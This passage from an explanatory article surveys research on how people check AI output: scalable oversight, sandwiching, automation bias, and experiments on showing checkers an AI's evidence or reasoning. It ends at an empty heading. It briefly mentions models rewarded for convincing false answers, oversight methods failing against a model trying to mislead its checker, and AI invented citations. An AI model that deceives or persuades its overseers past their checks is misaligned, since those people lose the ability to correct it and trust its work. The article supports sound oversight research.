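# How people with limited time or expertise can check the outputs of AI systems

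## What does checking an AI's output involve, and what makes it hard?

Checking an AI system's output means deciding whether an answer, a piece of code, a proof or a finished task is correct, or at least good enough to use. The checker may be someone reading a chatbot's answer at home, a contractor paid to grade answers, or a programmer about to let an AI run a command. Checkers often have too little time, or know less about the subject than the AI does. Researchers have proposed various ways to help them, most of which involve more AI, and experiments on these methods have given mixed results.

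### Too little time, or too little knowledge

A tenant who wants her deposit back and has no lawyer might ask a chatbot to summarise the law and get three pages citing a dozen court cases. Situations like this are now common. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in two Bay Area counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

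Those three pages could contain several kinds of mistakes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts such mistakes by what catches them. A cited case may not exist, which anyone can discover by typing the citation into a free lookup page. A real case may not support the chatbot's point, and someone has to read it carefully to find out. A later court may have overturned the case, which will show up in a citator, an index of how later courts treated each decision. Or the summary may concede something the tenant didn't need to concede, and only a lawyer who knows her case will notice.

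We can tell whether a person lacks time or expertise by asking whether they would find the error if they had more time. The tenant could find every fake citation herself in a free evening, so for that check she lacks only time. She lacks the expertise to spot the needless concession, which would still look like normal legal prose to her after a week of rereading the summary.

Many real checks are limited by both time and expertise. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a paper on people who ask an AI to plan software, attributes their trouble in verifying the result to limited "cognitive bandwidth" or too little knowledge of software development, and treats either as enough to make someone a weak supervisor. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A tool that finds the relevant paragraph helps someone in a hurry but does little for someone who cannot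 understand the paragraph.

Many errors in AI output get through because of inattention alone. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which filings cited AI-invented material, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the count at 2,334. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers, who know how to look up a case. Scientists also miss invented references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 did not exist. Preprint moderators and journals stopped only a fraction of them.

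The number of legal cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. If the trend holds, a growing share of the remaining errors will probably be ones that only a lawyer would notice.

### Where people do the checking

The tenant checks for herself and faces the consequences if she gets it wrong. AI developers also pay people to check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model towards the outputs they prefer. A rater's mistake then becomes part of the training. If raters cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the training rewards the model for being convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives this danger as a main reason for improving human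 judgement. Developers also use similar ratings in evaluation, to measure how often a model errs. Rating mistakes there make the measurement less accurate but don't change the model.

People also approve the actions of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, for instance by running commands on a computer. Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the many prompts led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean careless checking. Anthropic nonetheless decided in August 2026 to make an automatic classifier, rather than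 the user's approval, the default on most of its plans.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly ambitious goals for these overseers: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either would alone. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

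### Why checking can be easier than producing

Checking an answer can take far less work and skill than finding it. This is the main reason to hope that people can check a system that knows more than they do.

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 could take two dozen trial divisions by hand, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication, regardless of where the numbers came from. Some methods for supervising AI rely directly on this difference in effort. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) gives the example of training evaluators on easy problems and then using them on hard ones, on the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation.

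The multiplication is quick and checks the whole answer, because a correct product means the answer has no errors. A three-page legal summary has no such test. Any sentence could be wrong, even if the ones around it are right. If one sentence is wrong, someone who carefully checks a random half of them has only an even chance of finding it. Omissions are harder to catch because they aren't in any sentence. To notice that the chatbot left out a filing deadline, the tenant must already know about the deadline or go back to the statute, which is the work she asked the chatbot to do.

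Jain and colleagues paid people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and let them research online. The raters got through about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time on average. At that speed and accuracy, a rater would take about four hours to check a 100-sentence answer and would misjudge about 25 of the sentences. A computer can quickly and completely check a few kinds of output, such as formal proofs, but not most of what people ask AI systems to produce.

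### Scalable oversight, and how to measure it

Scalable oversight refers to methods, usually involving AI help, that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. The term has had two meanings. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of supervising AI when human oversight is limited, mostly by how much attention people can give. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, so the problem is mostly one of expertise. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can suggest merely getting through a large number of outputs. Scalable oversight is still largely a research subject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented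 case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

Measuring whether a method helps is harder than it looks. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of people answers the same questions unaided, and an equally skilled group sees the AI's answers before deciding. The numbers below are invented.

| | Unaided | Shown the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is right (80 questions) | 64 | 70 |
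| Correct where the AI is wrong (20 questions) | 12 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |

The catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the checker reaches the right verdict, has halved. The AI's answers look harmless if you measure only overall accuracy, which has not changed. If the checker is there to stop the AI's mistakes, the checker is now half as useful.

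The drop from 12 to 6 is a sign of over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong and so doing worse than without it. The table also shows under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. Of the 80 questions the AI gets right, people still get 10 wrong, even though they can see its answer. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on AI assistance for fact-checkers, Bridgers (2024) described both problems occurring even though the assistance raised accuracy overall, with accuracy falling on the items the assistant got wrong.

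The arithmetic gets less forgiving as AI improves. Let *p* be the share of items the AI gets right, *a* the checker's accuracy on those items, and *c* the catch rate. Then

overall accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

A gain of one percentage point in *a* cancels a loss of four points in *c* when *p* is 80%, and a loss of nineteen points when *p* is 95%. So the better the AI is, the less you can tell from the average whether anybody is catching its remaining errors.

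The catch rate also can't be judged alone, because a person who contradicts the AI every time catches all its errors but rejects all its correct answers. In Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with its classifier, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a poor catch rate of 13.6%, according to the software blog Hyrax.

In the invented example, a person who blindly copied the AI would score 80%, better than either group in the table, with a catch rate of zero. Complementarity is a demanding standard because it requires a person and an AI together to do better than the better of the two alone. Here, the pair would have to beat the AI's 80%. They could score 87% by still catching 12 wrong answers and accepting 75 of the 80 right ones.

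### Sandwiching

All these measures require someone to know the right answers. But in the situations of interest, the checker does not know them, and perhaps nobody does. Experimenters get around this by using reference answers from experts or an answer key and hiding them from the checker.

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) turned this into a research programme called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model's ability falls between that of a less capable group of people and that of experts. The less capable group then tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, using methods such as questioning it, training it, splitting the problem up or using other models. At the end, the experts score the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it would with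 feedback from software engineers.

It is essential to keep the experts out of training, and Cotra endorsed a commenter's demand that they be "completely and totally absent from the training process". If their knowledge leaks in, the experiment measures what the experts know. Their verdict is meant to be a temporary aid. The hope is to find methods that work on the first attempt without expert oversight, and then to use them where no expert is available.

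Another commenter pointed out that researchers can easily create non-experts by taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts. One experimental design can therefore cover both limited time and limited expertise. A more sceptical commenter compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows what she wants and draws up a contract with a lawyer who knows the law. Although people have been in this position for centuries, the commenter still expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to end up with a much better one.

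Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022, with a 52-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic. The model was weak by today's standards, so the numbers are out of date, but the set-up is still the template. They used two multiple-choice tasks. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge that participants lacked. QuALITY asks about short stories of some 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, which limited the attention they could give each story.

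Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with the model in any way they liked, and a separate 100 without it. The researchers then excluded one person from each task for scoring too high without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). These are the results for the remaining four people on each task.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
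| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both QuALITY and MMLU, people using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did alone, a result called complementarity. They questioned the model to test its answers. On QuALITY, they asked it for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. On MMLU, they asked it whether each answer option was true or false, starting a new conversation each time, and looked for contradictions.

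The results table doesn't give the share of the model's errors that participants caught, but it implies a minimum. Even if participants kept every answer the model got right when asked directly, they must have corrected about 43% of its wrong answers to reach their scores. It is unknown how many of those same questions they would have got right without the model, so they could still have relied on it too much in some cases despite their higher average. There are signs of over-reliance. With the model's help, participants' confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, and when the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also saw people accept false claims that sounded plausible.

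The test was also less demanding than Cotra's design. An answer key replaced the experts, nobody retrained the model, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Eight people and two quizzes are weak evidence for any general conclusion, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other studies of people working with AI found that the benefit depended heavily on the task.

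A larger difficulty is that sandwiching needs experts who can score the result, and nobody can do that for a system that outperforms every expert. Cotra argued that a method which works in many fields, and for people at many levels of skill, has a decent chance of continuing to work when the model moves from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. That seems reasonable for a small step, but there is evidence against it for a large one. Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games in 2025, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises their results as showing that every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A method that works with a model that makes honest mistakes may also fail with one that is trying to mislead the checker.

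There are some substitutes for the missing experts. One can wait to see whether a forecast comes true. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* is based on the observation that specialists who can't say which answer is right can often say that a particular answer is wrong. Its experiments used these partial judgments to evaluate models without the right answers. But the experiments used standard benchmarks, where people knew the right answers and could confirm that the method worked.

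## Why do people miss errors in AI output?

People miss many AI errors that they know enough to find, partly because checking takes effort and most checks turn up nothing.

### Whether a check is worth the trouble

Keep *p* for the share of items the AI gets right and *c* for the catch rate. Let *L* be the loss from an error that slips through and *k* the cost of checking one item. A check pays for itself only when

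(1 − *p*) × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose an AI gets 5% of invoices wrong, a clerk checking them finds 40% of the errors, and each missed error costs $100. Checking an invoice then saves 0.05 × 0.4 × $100 = $2 on average. If the clerk's time costs $30 an hour, a check that takes more than four minutes costs more than it saves.

If the AI improves until only 1% of its invoices are wrong, the gain from checking an invoice drops to 40 cents, or 48 seconds of the checker's time. Each remaining error does as much damage as before, but people have less reason to look for it. People who know less about a subject also gain less from checking, because they catch fewer errors. At the original error rate, someone who would spot only one error in ten gains 50 cents per invoice.

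Whether checking is worth the effort also depends on who bears the loss if the output is wrong. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Skipping the check may be sensible for the employee if a colleague or client has to deal with the mistakes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people roughly weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, mostly without noticing. The researchers tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. To check a suggestion, participants had to trace the route themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions on 25-by-25 mazes than on 10-by-10 ones,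 where tracing was easy. In another experiment, 114 people worked on 50-by-50 mazes and accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct answer than when they earned one cent. Another 15 people saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, with the line turning blue once it had gone through a wall. They could check the route at a glance, and they accepted no wrong suggestions.

Almost anyone can solve a maze with enough effort, but effort helps less when checking requires understanding the material. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' emissions reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the spelling and digit errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required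 them to understand the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The same experiment offered half of the workers a bonus, which made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small. It was £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, so an average worker could expect 7.5 pence for the whole job, while the maze solvers could earn 50 cents on a single maze. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers were already doing their best.

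Another part of the experiment better fits the explanation that people miss errors because they avoid effort. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But an employer who mainly wants errors caught should probably make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it.

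### Automation bias

Lack of effort doesn't fully explain why people miss errors, because people also abandon right answers that they have already worked out. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment modelled on drone warfare. Participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each classification at random. The participants' first answers were mostly right, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, says that "these people were really trying".

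Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image came a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

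| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the middle column includes any help the radiologists got from correct ones. Still, a group that gets four in five cases right with correct suggestions and one in five right with wrong ones is contributing little judgement of its own.

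AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixated less and for less time in those cases. The AI's suggestion therefore seems to have led them to stop searching before they found any evidence against it.

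Radiologists don't always defer to AI, though. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found that the radiologists gave them too little weight. The AI alone beat about three-quarters of the radiologists, but access to it did not make them more accurate on average. Moehring says in an interview (Krass, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, 2025) that this was partly because the radiologists treated the AI's assessment as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. The AI made them more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

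The two findings are compatible because people can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. Dratsch's figures are for cases where the AI is wrong, while Agarwal's are averages over all cases.

### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision aids at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. In a November 2026 essay, republished by the Kansas Press Association as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), she argues that this checking differs from producing something yourself and isn't necessarily easier.

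When an AI system is usually right, checking feels unproductive, and people gradually pay less attention. Airport security staff miss rare threats more often than common ones, because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. This effect further reduces the value of a check in the earlier calculation. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 40% to 20% for lack of practice at finding errors. A check is then worth 20 cents, instead of the 40 cents it would be worth if the catch rate had stayed at 40%.

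Most experiments probably understate this problem, because the AI in them is wrong so often. It erred on 20% of the mazes, on 30% of the later mammograms and on four of the seven emissions tables that counted towards the workers' scores. Beck and colleagues tested whether seeing correct output early on makes people less careful, and found that workers who first saw three correct figures did no worse afterwards than workers who first saw three wrong ones. But three tables can't reproduce the effect of using a tool for a year and finding almost no errors.

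Fluent writing may also mislead people. Feigh cites research showing that people find easily understood material more credible, and compares AI to an intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. Readers don't see the clumsy sentences that would make them suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls fluency's effect on checking plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The emissions experiment offers some indirect support, since workers were much better at catching typos than conceptual errors, and fluent AI text contains few typos.

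Checkers also have no clear point at which to stop, because they don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. A writer, by contrast, generally knows when a draft is good enough. The emissions workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones, which suggests that the errors didn't slow them down. After finding an error, someone still has to correct it and check again.

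People may also rely on AI more when they are less able to check its answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university. In the last round, 74% consulted ChatGPT about a difficult problem and 57% about a simple one, but they were less confident that they could prove the answer to the difficult one. Only 23 people took part in that round and there was no comparison group, so this is weak evidence at most.

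### Does expertise protect?

Teachers mark work often, so they should be good at noticing a wrong mark. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI system. Teachers then gave their own mark.

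When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou attributes the effect of the AI label on harsh suggestions to people seeing strictness in an AI as competence.

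The gap under the human label is arguably more worrying than the 22% that has drawn attention. Teachers had the answers marked for them, yet their final marks still differed from the fair mark by almost half of the three-point error. They seem to have moved towards the suggested number whoever it came from, and the AI label moved them slightly further.

The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology, and little or none among the others. Goulas and colleagues warn against reading too much into these comparisons, because the uncertainty ranges overlap for some of them. In the emissions experiment, however, workers who were sceptical of AI and automation were more accurate than those who viewed them favourably, mainly because the sceptics missed fewer errors.

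Experience with the exact task looks more protective. In the mammography table, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, though they still got more than half of those images wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the flag. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

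Trainee doctors with less experience were also worse at catching AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound, but only 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. These advanced residents also noticed that something was wrong with the estimates. Their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while that of the early-stage residents fell only from 4 to 3. The wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so the advanced residents might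 have missed subtler errors.

A medical degree alone does not seem to be enough to catch an AI's errors. DHInsights reports experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors failed to notice that an AI was misclassifying patients, even when the evidence was in front of them. The doctors did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. The most likely explanation is that people resist bad advice when they already have a firm answer to the particular question. They can get that answer from long training in the task, but not from professional standing.

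### Lawyers who don't look up the case

The lawyers in Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations failed in the same way outside the laboratory. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney who had promised not to repeat the mistake and then, as one justice noted, cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

Neither a lack of expertise nor the time checking takes explains why lawyers miss fake citations. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and settles whether the case exists, so *c* is close to 1. If one citation in 100 were fake and the resulting sanction cost the lawyer $5,000, each lookup would be worth about $50. A lawyer who skips it must be treating the chance of a fake as practically zero, or not thinking about it at all. Evidently, a lawyer can know that AI systems invent cases and still not suspect the citation on the screen.

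The database lists only the failures, of course. It can't tell us how many lawyers check every citation and never appear in it.

### Warnings, training and forced thinking

The easiest remedy is to warn people. Scientific American reports that researchers at Boston University had students use ChatGPT to summarise academic sources and do complex mathematics. Students who were warned that it often summarises such sources inaccurately were significantly more likely to verify the summaries. A warning that it struggles with complex mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they trusted the AI's mathematics anyway, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline.

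Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found that priming radiologists with different attitudes to AI made no significant difference to their errors.

Results for training are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites an earlier preprint whose title states its result: *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). Megalokonomou, who is now developing a course for teachers, says "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". She wants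 to show teachers specifically when their own judgement is likely to be wrong. The evidence from the radiology residents suggests that an apprenticeship in the task itself works better than either approach, but it takes a long time.

Feedback and cash rewards can also reduce people's deference to faulty AI, though neither eliminates it. In experiments at the Wharton School on what the researchers call "cognitive surrender", participants deferred less when they learned after each item whether they had been right and earned cash for correct answers.

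Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are interruptions that push people to analyze a problem, such as a waiting period, a checklist or a rule that they must give their own answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative hypothesis before settling on a diagnosis.

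Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard ran the best-known test of forcing functions with AI advice in 2021, recruiting about 200 people online. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that when the simulated AI was wrong, participants who faced forcing functions did better than those who only saw explanations. The participants who faced forcing functions disliked the experience, and the benefit went mostly to people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions.

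Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions physicians who grow tired of alerts.

Answering first may not be enough, either. Participants in the drone experiment answered before the robot spoke and still changed their minds. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also had participants interpret X-rays before they saw the AI's reading. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. Those losses are much smaller than the ones in the mammography experiment. Answering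 first may have helped limit them, but the tasks and measures differ too much to be sure.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union has nonetheless made awareness of automation bias part of its law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, for instance in education, asylum or criminal proceedings, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable the overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

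The Act originally scheduled Article 14 to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as the ones just mentioned. Whether the article binds anyone yet depends on what happened to that proposal.

The main objection is that the article assumes an ability that people in the experiments often didn't show. The warnings were meant to create something close to awareness, and they had little effect. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the awareness duty falls on the provider, who doesn't control the overseer or the workplace, where some of the causes of automation bias lie. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because showing that bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and often nobody knows that.

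In the law's defence, human oversight did work in some of the experiments. The advanced residents resisted bad advice, and the maze solvers rejected every wrong route when the error was obvious. One could read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring conditions like these, so that appointing an untrained and hurried overseer would not count. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias, which would give regulators a firmer criterion than "awareness" for testing a system.

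## What should a checker be shown: the AI's verdict, its reasoning or its evidence?

Designers can control what a checker sees. Suppose an AI assistant has checked a sentence in the tenant's legal summary. It could show her its verdict (the sentence is wrong), its reasoning, or its evidence, such as the relevant passage of the statute. In several experiments, people who saw the evidence without the AI's reasoning accepted fewer of its mistakes than people who saw both. But the evidence stopped helping once people had practised the task.

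### The hope that explanations expose errors

People can do better with an AI that explains itself without using the explanations to catch its mistakes. By 2020 several studies had found that people did better with such an AI than alone, which seemed to confirm that they could notice when its reasons made no sense and reject the answer. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the AI alone would usually have done better still, so people could have improved just by copying it more often.

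In one study, 1,626 people did tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as a person: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words from the review or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

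On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those errors for themselves. Higher-quality explanations, written by one of the researchers, didn't significantly improve on the AI's own for either kind of review.

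Language models can write explanations that are more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked online workers whether tricky claims based on Wikipedia were true. Unaided workers were right 59% of the time, compared with 74% for those who read an explanation from ChatGPT and 73% for those who read ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Checking a claim took about a minute with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs, so explanations looked like the better tool.

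ChatGPT's explanations look much worse when we consider only the claims it got wrong, about a fifth of the total. On those claims, workers who read the explanations scored 35%, compared with 49% for unaided workers and 54% for those who read the paragraphs. Workers who had both scored 43%, although they spent as long on each claim as those who had only the paragraphs. Each group had just 16 people, so the smaller differences could be chance. The version of ChatGPT is also long out of date, but experiments with later models found much the same pattern.

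### Testing the parts of a fact-check separately

The most thorough of these experiments comes from Jain and colleagues, whose raters judged whether single sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The researchers trained another Gemini model to fact-check the sentences in five steps. One of their illustrations concerns a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C:

1. The assistant splits the sentence into claims, here that strawberries contain vitamin C and that they supply a significant share of a person's daily needs.
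2. It searches the web until it has enough information about each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the results. According to one page, adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day. Another lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries.
4. It explains what the quotations imply for each claim and gives a verdict on each.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

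The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict as the assistant's answer and the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

The assistant was right about 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, well above the average rater. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about 60.5% of those, a lower share than unaided people got right. A person's judgement is therefore most useful on these sentences, and having people rate them while the AI rated the rest did better than the AI alone. But an assistant that is wrong about two in five of these sentences can easily do harm.

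Ten groups of about 72 people took part. One worked unaided. Another saw only the search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, with the quotations included whenever the reasoning was. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone with an assistant read warnings that it could be misleading. These are the results for three of the groups:

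| Shown to raters | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures. The caption to the paper's main chart gives 69.3% for unaided raters, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

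Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. But its overall lead over most of the displays that showed more was small enough to be due to chance. It is clearer that wrong verdicts shown with reasoning did harm, lowering accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

A wrong verdict shown on its own had no statistically clear effect on raters' accuracy, but a wrong verdict with a confidence score made them less accurate. This happened even though the score on these sentences was never above 62% and raters could read an explanation of what it meant. Neither search results without selected quotations nor the two opposing outputs helped or harmed accuracy. Raters may have ignored them.

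In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to raters who were at least 80% accurate, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were misled as much as before. The bonus does seem to have made unaided raters try harder, since their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67.1%, up from 61.4% without it. Unlike the maze solvers in the earlier experiment, the raters who saw reasoning and verdicts couldn't avoid the AI's errors through effort alone.

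### Why evidence misleads less

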